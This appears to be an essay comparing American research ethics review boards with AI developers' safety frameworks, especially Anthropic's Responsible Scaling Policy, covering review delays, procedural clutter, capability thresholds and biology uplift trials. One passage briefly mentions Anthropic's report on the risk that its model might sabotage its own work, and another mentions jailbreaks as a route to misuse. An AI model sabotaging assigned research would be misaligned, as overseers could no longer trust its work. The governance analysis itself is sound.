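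OHRP, by contrast, has lost much of its capacity. Its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), ended the advisory committee on 31 March 2025, according to the department's *SACHRP Committee* page. That July, HHS dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, after six months. Defino (2025), in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*, reports that Klote had just arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for someone to study parts of the revised rule. The advocacy group Public Citizen says the office has about ten staff left and would need about 40 to be fully staffed. In December 2025, HHS told GAO that the cuts were slowing its work on choosing which boards to inspect.

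The department may nevertheless change the rules again. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a critical newsletter article, reports that HHS has given notice of a rule that would loosen the Common Rule, which HHS says no longer fits modern research. Without a measure of what the current protections achieve, officials will find it hard to tell how much protection participants would lose.

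### The price of many reviews

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006) describes the burden of ethics review on an observational study of primary care clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Green and colleagues designed the study to qualify for expedited review and sent it to 43 sites. One site exempted it, ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky.

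Getting through review took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, which is more than two years' work for one full-time employee, or about 109 hours per site. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. About three-quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission, mostly because of the wording of the consent document, while only 12 per cent required any change to procedure or substance.

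Some of the changes were irrelevant, and others were potentially harmful. Twenty-three sites required sections in the consent form that did not apply to the study. Five wanted doctors to sign a health-privacy authorisation, although the researchers were not asking for the doctors' health information. Twelve sites asked for provisions that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

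This is strong evidence that the boards did not all apply the same standard, since they reviewed the same study. It is weaker evidence of how burdensome review normally is, because sending one study to 43 separate boards is close to the worst case. The boards were also only one source of delay. Many sites needed a local investigator who had no real role in the research, and about a fifth of the sites lost that person along the way.

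*Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* describes a similar problem at 48 Veterans Affairs facilities. The researchers cut the median time to approval from 255 days to 94 between two phases of recruitment, mainly by hiring someone experienced with review boards. Separate research and development committees took up most of the time, and the ethics boards added only two to four weeks. But many of those committees wanted to see the essentials of the ethics application first, so it's hard to say which gate caused the wait.

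Elsewhere, review was quick. In the multisite study described in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, the boards at 14 sites approved the project an average of 14 days after receiving it, though the sites had taken 45 days to submit the application. The coordinating centre had given each site materials to help with the process, and according to the article, this help was part of the reason the boards behaved similarly.

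Slow review may also be concentrated in a few committees. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* followed 807 protocols through 15 committees. Three committees had a median review time of 57 days, compared with 28.5 for the other twelve, and accounted for 82 per cent of the unusually long reviews. Committees that met more often were faster. A university with a slow committee could probably save considerable time without changing its standard of review.

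### The Michigan checklist

In the Keystone project, hospitals in Michigan worked with Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care. Staff washed their hands, covered the patient and themselves with sterile barriers, cleaned the skin with chlorhexidine, avoided the groin where possible, and removed catheters once they were no longer needed. The project also trained staff, let nurses stop a doctor who skipped a step, and reported infection rates back to each unit.

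*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reports results from 103 intensive care units. The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

The study had no control group, so other improvements in hospital care may account for some of the fall in infections. When English hospitals later ran a similar programme, Matching Michigan, infections also dropped steeply, but they were falling even in units that had not yet started it. Its evaluators attributed much of the drop to a wider trend. The five steps were already recommended practice, and none of this suggests that they were dangerous.

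Johns Hopkins had decided that the project did not need full ethics review. After a complaint, OHRP concluded in November 2007 that the project was research on human subjects and that the university had wrongly treated it as exempt. The hospitals were testing whether a package of measures worked, and they had published the results. That December, the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande reported in The New York Times that Johns Hopkins had halted the project in Michigan and its plans to extend it to New Jersey and Rhode Island.

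After public criticism, OHRP announced in February 2008 that the Michigan hospitals could continue using the checklist. It reasoned that they were now using it only to improve care, which the regulations do not cover. OHRP did not withdraw its view that the original project had been research, but it added that a board could probably have used expedited review and waived informed consent.

The interruption of about three months probably did little direct harm, since doctors could still wash their hands and use chlorhexidine as ordinary care. It is more troubling that the decision depended on whether the project counted as research, when the risk to patients had not changed between November and February. A hospital could avoid the problem by following the same steps without studying the results, but its patients would face the same risks and other hospitals would have less to learn from.

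Keystone was unusually prominent, but the difficulty is common. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research*, which draws on work at Veterans Affairs hospitals, warns that review boards may impede other research on putting proven treatments into practice.

### What a month of delay can cost

When a trial is testing a treatment that works, delaying it leads to avoidable deaths. The ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, tested aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Within five weeks, 13.2 per cent of the patients who received neither drug had died of heart or other vascular causes, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who received both.

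Suppose that 100,000 patients a year are eligible for the combined treatment and that all of them would receive it as soon as the results came out. The cost of a month's delay is then

100,000 ÷ 12 × (0.132 − 0.080) ≈ 430 deaths.

Six months would cost about 2,600. These are large numbers for a delay that a review office might consider routine.

Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, argues in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that American consent and review rules delayed the ISIS-2 heart attack trial by months. British doctors had more freedom to decide how much to tell a patient having a heart attack, while American hospitals had to use long consent forms, which slowed recruitment.

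The arithmetic is sound, but review rules may not have caused deaths on this scale. The delay is inferred, since nobody observed how quickly American hospitals would have recruited patients under British rules, and hospitals can be slow to join a trial for other reasons. Consent requirements also come from a legal and moral tradition broader than the review boards, so hospitals would still have needed consent forms without the boards.

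Doctors change their practice gradually after a trial is published. If only a quarter of eligible patients would have received the treatment at first, a month's delay would lead to about 110 deaths. Some patients could already have benefited from streptokinase, because a large Italian trial had reported in 1986 that it reduced deaths when used alone. The calculation for ISIS-2 should therefore count only the deaths that the new results would have prevented.

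ISIS-2 is also a famous success, and most trials do not find a treatment that saves five lives in every hundred patients. If one trial in ten found one that effective and the other nine made no difference to survival, a month's delay would cause an average of 43 deaths per trial on the same assumptions. That is still serious enough to justify a lot of effort to make review faster, but estimates of how many people the existing delays have killed deserve less confidence.

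### The case for the boards

Defenders of the boards fairly complain that this evidence is lopsided. A research consortium at the University of Pennsylvania notes that researchers have studied the system's burdens well and its benefits very little, partly because it is easier to document a harm that happens than one that review prevented. A delayed trial leaves dates and invoices, but if a board persuades an investigator to lower a dose, a volunteer whom the higher dose would have injured never finds out.

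Some of the benefit of ethics review may come before the board sees a protocol. Researchers who expect to be questioned about a risky procedure may leave it out of the first draft. Even a comparison of protocols before and after review would not show this effect.

The hazards that ethics review is meant to prevent are real. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who was controlling a rare liver disorder with diet and medication, volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He died in September 1999, four days after researchers infused him with a modified virus. Federal investigators found that the researchers had enrolled him even though his ammonia level was above the protocol's limit, and had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a related treatment.

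Gelsinger's death is a good argument for independent oversight, because his researchers had strong professional and financial reasons to continue. It is weaker evidence that boards protect participants. The university's board had approved the trial, as required, and some of the worst failures happened afterwards. As Nichelle Cobb of the accrediting body told the 2024 webinar, a good board can't prevent every harm if the research team doesn't follow the approved plan. To prevent another such death, a board would need to learn about side effects while the trial was running and have the power to stop it.

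The critics' evidence has a similar weakness. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, searched for all the primary data on the time and money review takes and the restrictions it places on research. The 52 studies they found showed that boards impose some burden, but were too limited to estimate its size or support a policy for reform. The exception was research at several centres, where review by many local boards was likely to be burdensome.

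Silberman and Kahn counted a cost as a burden only if it added nothing to participants' protection, which is why the total is so hard to find. Forty hours spent on a protocol could be entirely wasted or very well spent, and a timesheet doesn't show which. Finding out how much of the cost is waste requires measuring the protection first.

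## Why thin evidence pushes review toward procedure

When reviewers can't show that a decision prevented harm, they can still show that they followed the rules, so supervisors and inspectors judge them on procedure. Officials add steps after each scandal and seldom remove any, because showing that a step is useless would require the same missing outcome data. Research on organisations and workplace safety supports each of these claims, but much of it is theory, and the field studies are small.

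### From results to steps

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations have many departments, policies and rules that seem to have little to do with their work because having the expected structure makes them look legitimate. Legitimacy brings them money and protects them from criticism, whether or not the structure is efficient. Looking legitimate matters most when outsiders find the product hard to judge. Nobody can inspect a high school graduate the way a customer inspects a car, so schools have to satisfy rules about teachers' credentials and courses of study.

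Such organisations also tend to avoid measuring their results, since the results might embarrass them. Meyer and Rowan cite hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates. Inspection becomes a ceremony, and accreditors and government agencies go along with it by accepting credentials at face value. Procedure is also useful after a failure, because a manager whose plan went wrong can point to the economists' forecasts behind it, even if nobody read them.

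The paper offers six propositions with illustrations and suggests studies that could test them, but contains no data. Its argument also only partly fits review boards, because Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to have formal rules but do something else in practice, whereas the hypercompliant boards that Babb describes followed the rules exactly.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, describe means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the policy has a weak or unknown link to the goal. An example is an AI developer that runs every test its policy requires without knowing whether the scores predict misuse. This differs from a gap between policy and practice, in which a developer publishes a testing policy but skips the tests. Bromley and Powell expect organisations with means-ends decoupling to become more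 complex, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main purpose.

Ethics review in the US has done all three: it has set up specialist offices, revised the Common Rule and spent hours on the wording of consent forms. But Bromley and Powell built their argument by reviewing other people's research, and one more matching case doesn't test it, because a system that protected people well might also hire specialists and revise its rules.

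The accounting scholar Michael Power explains how checking changes the work being checked. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment since the early 1980s. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) adds that organisations build records and controls to give auditors something to inspect, much as universities did after the federal shutdowns. Power also argues that people who know a measure is distorted can still come to treat it as a plain fact about their performance after using it for long enough.

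Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses three criticisms of the book: that it concentrated on the UK, gave no mechanism, and "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning it chose cases where the effect had already appeared. The 2019 model supplies a mechanism. The sampling problem is harder to fix, because we can't estimate how often auditing goes wrong from only the cases where it did.

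Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, apply similar reasoning to industrial safety. "Safety work" is whatever an organisation does to manage safety, such as training and inspections, while "the safety of work" is the actual prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely hard to demonstrate, so organisations offer evidence of safety work instead.

This too is a theoretical model, but some fieldwork supports it. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals often could not name an objective for their tasks. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe a worse outcome, in which safety activities make people confident without good reason. Their historical examples, some in accident analyses, are enough to establish that the problem exists, though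 it is much easier to spot after an accident than before one.

### Why steps accumulate

The most direct evidence on how steps pile up comes from construction. In *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues define clutter as the part of a safety activity that takes time and attention without making the work safer. They ran three focus groups and watched work on 11 building sites. A summary by the Australian safety institute AIHS, *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), reports that the groups included 29 safety professionals and that the researchers observed work for about 200 hours. One participant spent more than 90 minutes every morning filling in overlapping forms before work could start. A supervisor described a crew that heard the same hazard information in three meetings on one day, all for the same task.

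Drawing on earlier work, Raheemy and colleagues explain that safety tasks are easier to add than to remove. Accidents regularly prompt people to add tasks, but hardly anything prompts them to remove one. The new rules often apply well beyond the kind of work that led to the accident.

*Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same from 18 interviews with contractors, clients, regulators, unions and others in Australian construction. An employers' representative said the documents setting out how to do risky jobs safely had grown to 60 or 90 pages. Nobody read them, so firms added a short card for assessing hazards on the spot, but kept the long documents. Another problem was outside audits. One contractor had four or five auditors examining its safety system each year, and it kept changing the system because they disagreed about what should be in it.

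Unlike ethics review, the construction industry counts its injuries. It employs 9 per cent of Australian workers and had 23 per cent of the country's work-related deaths in 2023. But a site manager can't tell from an industry total how much one form contributes to safety. If the manager drops the form and nobody is badly hurt that year, that is weak evidence that the form was unnecessary, because probably nobody would have been badly hurt with it either. If somebody is hurt, investigators will ask who dropped the form. A manager who removes a step therefore risks blame and has almost no chance of being proved right.

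These studies rely heavily on the opinions of people who dislike the paperwork and may underrate it. Raheemy and colleagues say more evidence is needed before anyone can claim that clutter causes serious injuries. Lim and colleagues warn that nobody has tested what happens when firms remove supposed clutter, so removing it could take away real protection.

Review steps are sometimes removed. The revised Common Rule ended annual review for most minimal-risk studies. Federal agencies took nearly eight years from their first proposals to make this change, but because it applied to everyone, no single board had to take the blame for doing less.

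### Which way a gate drifts

Thin evidence also makes it easier for reviewers' own incentives to decide the outcome. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a project is dangerous, *H* the cost of approving a dangerous project, and *D* the cost of stopping a safe one. Stopping is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means when

*p* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*).

If approving a dangerous project does 99 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, counting everyone affected, the right policy is to stop any project with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. A review board that feels all the blame for approving a dangerous project, but only a tenth of the harm from delaying a safe one, will stop projects when that chance is above about 0.1 per cent. A developer that feels all the harm from delay, but expects to bear only a tenth of the harm from a dangerous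 project, will carry on until the chance reaches about 9 per cent.

If good evidence puts the chance of danger at 50 per cent, or at 0.01 per cent, all three policies lead to the same decision. Their decisions differ only when the estimate falls between 0.1 and 9 per cent, and weak tests leave many estimates in that range.

The assumptions about incentives are realistic. People blame an IRB when a volunteer dies, but the patients who would have benefited from an earlier trial rarely know that it was late. The suspensions around 2000 gave universities another reason to be cautious. An AI developer that delays its own product loses revenue immediately and may lose its lead to a competitor. The harm it is guarding against may never happen, and if it does, much of it will fall on other people. IRBs are therefore likely to drift toward caution and developers toward leniency.

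Drift toward either caution or leniency can turn a review gate into procedure. A cautious board may demand another form regardless of the study's risks, and a lenient developer may run all its tests and release the model whatever they find.

### Cases that do not fit

Some boards have been too lenient, as the Johns Hopkins board was with the hexamethonium study. The prediction works better if boards are trying to avoid blame, which is only loosely connected to injury. In the Veterans Affairs study of 43 sites, twelve boards asked for provisions that would have increased the risk to participants, and it is hard to explain those requests as excessive concern for participants' safety.

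Universities also want research money, so they have a reason to avoid delay, and their review offices became faster from the mid-2000s. Commercial boards, whose income depends on fees, should feel this pressure more and lean toward leniency. There is little evidence on whether they do, partly because most of the boards that researchers approached refused to be studied.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the clearest exception among developers, since the company acted cautiously while still in doubt. But the Hugging Face break-in had just made the harm less hypothetical. Developers may be most careful just after an accident and relax as the memory fades.

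Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

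Two weeks later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund worried that this made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look, mainly because the new policy requires regular Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals. However, the goals are not binding, and the reporting still comes largely from the company.

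Later revisions tightened some review requirements and loosened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to approve the external reviewers of its Risk Reports. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the unredacted reports, and instead required that at least 200 employees see them. The same revision required the public versions to show where the company had removed material.

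Anthropic loosened the commitment that could have hurt it most, and several of the duties it added are about reporting, which rarely delays a release. This is limited evidence from one company, but it suggests that a developer can weaken the consequences it commits to while producing more safety documents.

### What Anthropic disclosed in October 2024

Anthropic found four lapses when it reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. We can learn almost nothing about risk from two of them. Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and says its teams used the time to improve the tests. It also replaced the policy's sample tasks for testing a model's autonomy with ones it thought were a better measure, but didn't update the policy.

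The other two shortcomings matter more. Some evaluations left out basic methods of drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model tested without these methods can look safer than it is. In one domain, the tests also were not designed to establish the policy's safety margin, which allowed for a sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power). Without that margin, a model that passes one round of tests could cross a threshold before the next.

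Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk, partly because its models had scored well short of the thresholds. But those scores came from the same evaluations, so weak testing would have made the models look further from the thresholds than they were.

In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, challenged Anthropic's claim that the risk of substantial under-elicitation, meaning a failure to bring out what the model could do, was low. Stein-Perlman quoted one of Anthropic's earlier evaluation reports, which said that testers had probably under-elicited the model's capabilities substantially. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have closed the gap. Stein-Perlman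 also thought the model was unlikely to have crossed the thresholds. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but the support for it came from an expert judgement about the size of the gap, not from the company's compliance record.

The public announcement made the lapses sound more procedural than they were. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentions the three-day delay first, describes the elicitation problem as a missed chance to get "slightly better model performance", and leaves out the safety margin. Someone who read only the announcement could easily think a late test was the main problem.

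Anthropic then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. If so, the company noticed that a procedure was working against its purpose and corrected it within about a year, far faster than federal officials have managed with IRBs. But a longer interval also suits a developer that wants to release models quickly, and the change alone doesn't show which motive mattered more. Stein-Perlman thought six months was acceptable for now. Once models came closer to being dangerous, Stein-Perlman would want developers to test the final version before release, while recognising that this would delay releases and tempt developers to rush the tests.

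Anthropic drew two general lessons, that its policy needed more flexibility and that it should track compliance better. Better tracking would reveal a missed deadline, but it would reveal weak elicitation only if someone had first defined adequate elicitation. Anthropic began to define it by setting a minimum standard that required testers to train the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse fewer requests before evaluating it. It also began systematically tracking missing techniques. It had no fix for the safety margin because its methods could not yet support confident predictions, and the new policy acknowledged this.

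### When procedure is worth having

Some of the scholars who explain how procedure goes wrong also defend it. Rae and Provan think that organisations may need safety work to make sense of an uncertain world, and that without it they could not persuade anyone to let them operate. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether ceremonial organisations are effective overall, but they suggest that shared rules, by committing people to act in good faith, may do more good in the long run than efficiency in each daily task. Power argues that records can turn a vague value into something an organisation can see and act on. For example, health economists talked about the cost of patient care, but hospitals could not manage it until accountants measured it.

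These are reasons to think procedure can help, but the value of consistency depends on whether the rule suits the case. The Michigan hospitals had good grounds for making every doctor follow the same five steps, because each had a plausible link to infection. The 43 Veterans Affairs boards could have saved researchers a lot of work by agreeing on one set of requirements, but participants would have gained nothing if all the boards had agreed on a consent section that didn't apply to the study.

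Records are valuable when they are detailed enough for someone to prove the reviewers wrong. Stein-Perlman could dispute Anthropic's reassurance about its testing because an earlier report had plainly described the testing's weaknesses. Minutes recording only that a board "discussed the risks" would not have made this possible.

A duty to stop and think is valuable if people have time to think and the answer isn't already decided. Raheemy and colleagues argue that clutter depends on how people carry out an activity, so a pre-job briefing can be useful at one firm and a waste of time at another. The briefing helps if the right workers attend, at the right moment, and use what they hear. A crew hearing about the same hazards for the third time that day is unlikely to notice a new one.

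Even a useful procedure can do harm if people mistake completing it for evidence of safety, as in Rae and Alexander's cases of false assurance. Reviewers can reduce that danger by recording what they could not test, so that the decision-maker does not assume a complete file means the review found no problems.

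## Setting thresholds that evidence can settle

A capability threshold describes an ability that would make an AI model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. It is useful only if the developer can tell when a model has that ability. Anthropic has reworded its thresholds repeatedly since 2023, but for both biological weapons and automated AI research, it still had models that it could not confidently place above or below the threshold.

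### From a feared harm to a test

Developers start with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. In Anthropic's main threat model for biological weapons, the person has some scientific training but lacks the skill to make a dangerous pathogen and release it. An AI model crosses the threshold if it can provide much of the skill that person lacks.

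Testing this directly would mean asking people to make a weapon, so testers rely on substitutes. One quick method is to ask the model questions about virology. Testers can also ask volunteers to plan an attack on paper, with and without the model's help. A third method is to have novices practise the relevant laboratory techniques on harmless material, which takes months but resembles the real threat much more closely.

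The danger of automated AI research is that models speed up AI progress so much that other threats arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Testers give models research and programming tasks and compare their results with those of skilled people. A computer can mark many of these set tasks, but a researcher's job also includes deciding what is worth working on.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to do four things before treating a model as safely below a threshold. The company had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most serious threats. Its tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills. Testers had to try to elicit those skills from a version of the model without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have. The company also had to estimate how much the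 results might improve before the next round of tests.

A low score is therefore only part of the argument. If the testers overlooked a kind of attack, the conclusion may be wrong even when the score is accurate.

### How Anthropic's biology thresholds changed

The threshold in the 2023 policy was whether access to a model would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with access to only search engines and textbooks. This was close to what Anthropic cared about, but no test measures the risk of a catastrophe.

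By May 2025, Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. That made testing easier, since researchers can recruit people with science degrees and see what they manage to do. But Anthropic left "significantly" undefined, so researchers could measure the help precisely and still not know whether it met the threshold.

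Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) limited this threshold to chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helps someone make a small amount of poison no longer meets it. The drawback is that testers now have to judge both whether a novice could make a weapon and how much damage it could do.

A separate threshold covers novel weapons. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May 2026. A model now reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Testers can therefore compare the model with a specific group of people, although they may struggle to recruit enough of them. Anthropic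 also lowered the harm required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse.

### How the threshold for AI research changed

The 2023 policy had no threshold for AI research. Its nearest equivalent was a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. A model reached it by succeeding on half of the listed tasks, which were easy to score but had too little to do with serious harm. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that these abilities, at that level, did not call for stricter safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing.

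In the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger the threshold too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are fair points, but outsiders could no longer look up which result would count as crossing the threshold.

The October 2024 revision also added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split in two the following March. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. An appendix defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year on average, so the upper level meant growth of roughly 35 ×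 35, or more than 1,000-fold, in a year.

Anthropic could rule out both levels by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This shortcut worked only while models failed at those tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take an engineer five hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours. After that, Anthropic had to rely more on subjective judgement.

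In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher test and asked only whether a model could double the 2018–2024 pace of progress. That raised the threshold, because a model could replace junior researchers without doubling the pace of progress. Some readers were also unsure whether the doubling referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant capabilities. The distinction matters because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily make AI improve twice as fast.

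Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still in force in early December, gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. If AI normally improved ninefold in a year, measured in effective compute, doubling the rate would fit two normal years of improvement into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

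The doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic added the second condition in July 2026 to exclude a case in which AI tools make a dramatic difference but other factors slow progress by as much, so overall progress might continue at a steady rate.

The overall pace of progress is easier to measure than whether a model could replace a researcher. But Anthropic has to compare that pace with what it would have been without significant help from AI, and its researchers no longer work without that help. Its baseline is the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, and that baseline gets older every year. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

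### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on biology

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the High level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead sets its threshold by whether, in a set of reference scenarios, the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

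OpenAI's version is easier to test, because a trial can compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. The fixed date also helps, because if testers compared each model with the latest one on the market, every model might look only slightly more dangerous than the last and never reach the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also uses a fixed baseline, the best models of 2023.

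Google DeepMind's version is closer to what matters, but a trial can't supply most of the numbers it needs. Somebody has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how many victims there would be, and careful analysts could reach very different answers. These estimates are more useful for explaining the choice of threshold than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed it.

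OpenAI's wording also left uncertainty. In July 2025 the company applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

### The ASL-3 activation

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had never applied to a model before. Anthropic had ruled out that its previous models had crossed the biology threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed it. Its policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same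 day without the new safeguards.

Part of the evidence was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, against 25 per cent for those with only the internet, according to the system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model. A much better plan is a worrying sign, but the person who wrote it may still be unable to carry it out.

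To prevent misuse, Anthropic used classifiers that screened users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. It also made the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process the weights. It reasoned that the biological threat came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That may be right, but a thief could also give many people an unguarded model by posting the weights online. The timing also makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because of the threat or because of the release date.

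In February 2026, nine months after the activation, Anthropic still could not say whether its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

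### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial published that same month, shows how hard the question is to settle. The research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

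Four of the 77 novices with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, but this could have been due to chance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

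This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, since a novice with AI was still very unlikely to complete the whole process. It is also a reason to doubt tests that use written plans. Opus 4 had multiplied scores for written plans by about two and a half, and the lab trial showed no comparable increase, although the two trials used different tasks and participants. But so few people finished that the lab trial could not rule out a substantial effect. Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by the time the results appeared.

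### Who bears the error

When the evidence is this unclear, the decision depends on the burden of proof. A developer can wait to add safeguards until someone shows that a model is dangerous, or it can add them unless someone shows that the model is safe.

Suppose tests are inconclusive for ten models, one of which is dangerous. If a developer waits for proof of danger, it releases all ten without extra safeguards, and any harm from the dangerous one falls on the public. Requiring proof of safety would mean adding safeguards to all ten, but for nine of them the developer would waste money and block biologists' legitimate questions unnecessarily.

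Requiring proof of safety also gives the developer a reason to improve its tests, because a better test might show that a harmless model doesn't need restrictions. If the developer may continue until someone proves the model is dangerous, the developer, which usually runs the tests itself, benefits from weak ones.

It may become impossible to show that a model is safe. Once every new model passes the quick biology tests, a developer that requires proof of safety will restrict every model whatever else it finds, and the capability test becomes procedure. The developer would do better to spend the effort on testing its safeguards, which can also fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic was late to discover an eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

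Cost also matters. Anthropic found that it could introduce ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but more capable models might need security that can stop the world's best-equipped state hackers, which the research institute RAND considers "currently not possible". Requiring proof of safety would then effectively ban such models. That may be the right policy, but no company is likely to keep to it alone. Version 3.0 dropped both the general rule for unclear cases and the commitment to pause.

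Williams and Freund think, on balance, that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. But a developer could keep the rule where safeguards are practical, as they were in May 2025, and say openly where it no longer applies. Version 3.4 has no general rule for unclear results, so outsiders can't tell how Anthropic will handle the next one.

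The ambiguity also made it harder to persuade governments and other developers to act, which Anthropic had hoped crossing a threshold would help it do. Its own doubts were reason enough to protect its own models, but they were a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

### When models outgrow the tests

The tests for AI research have also become too easy for models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once models could complete nearly all of them, the estimates became very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that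 correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

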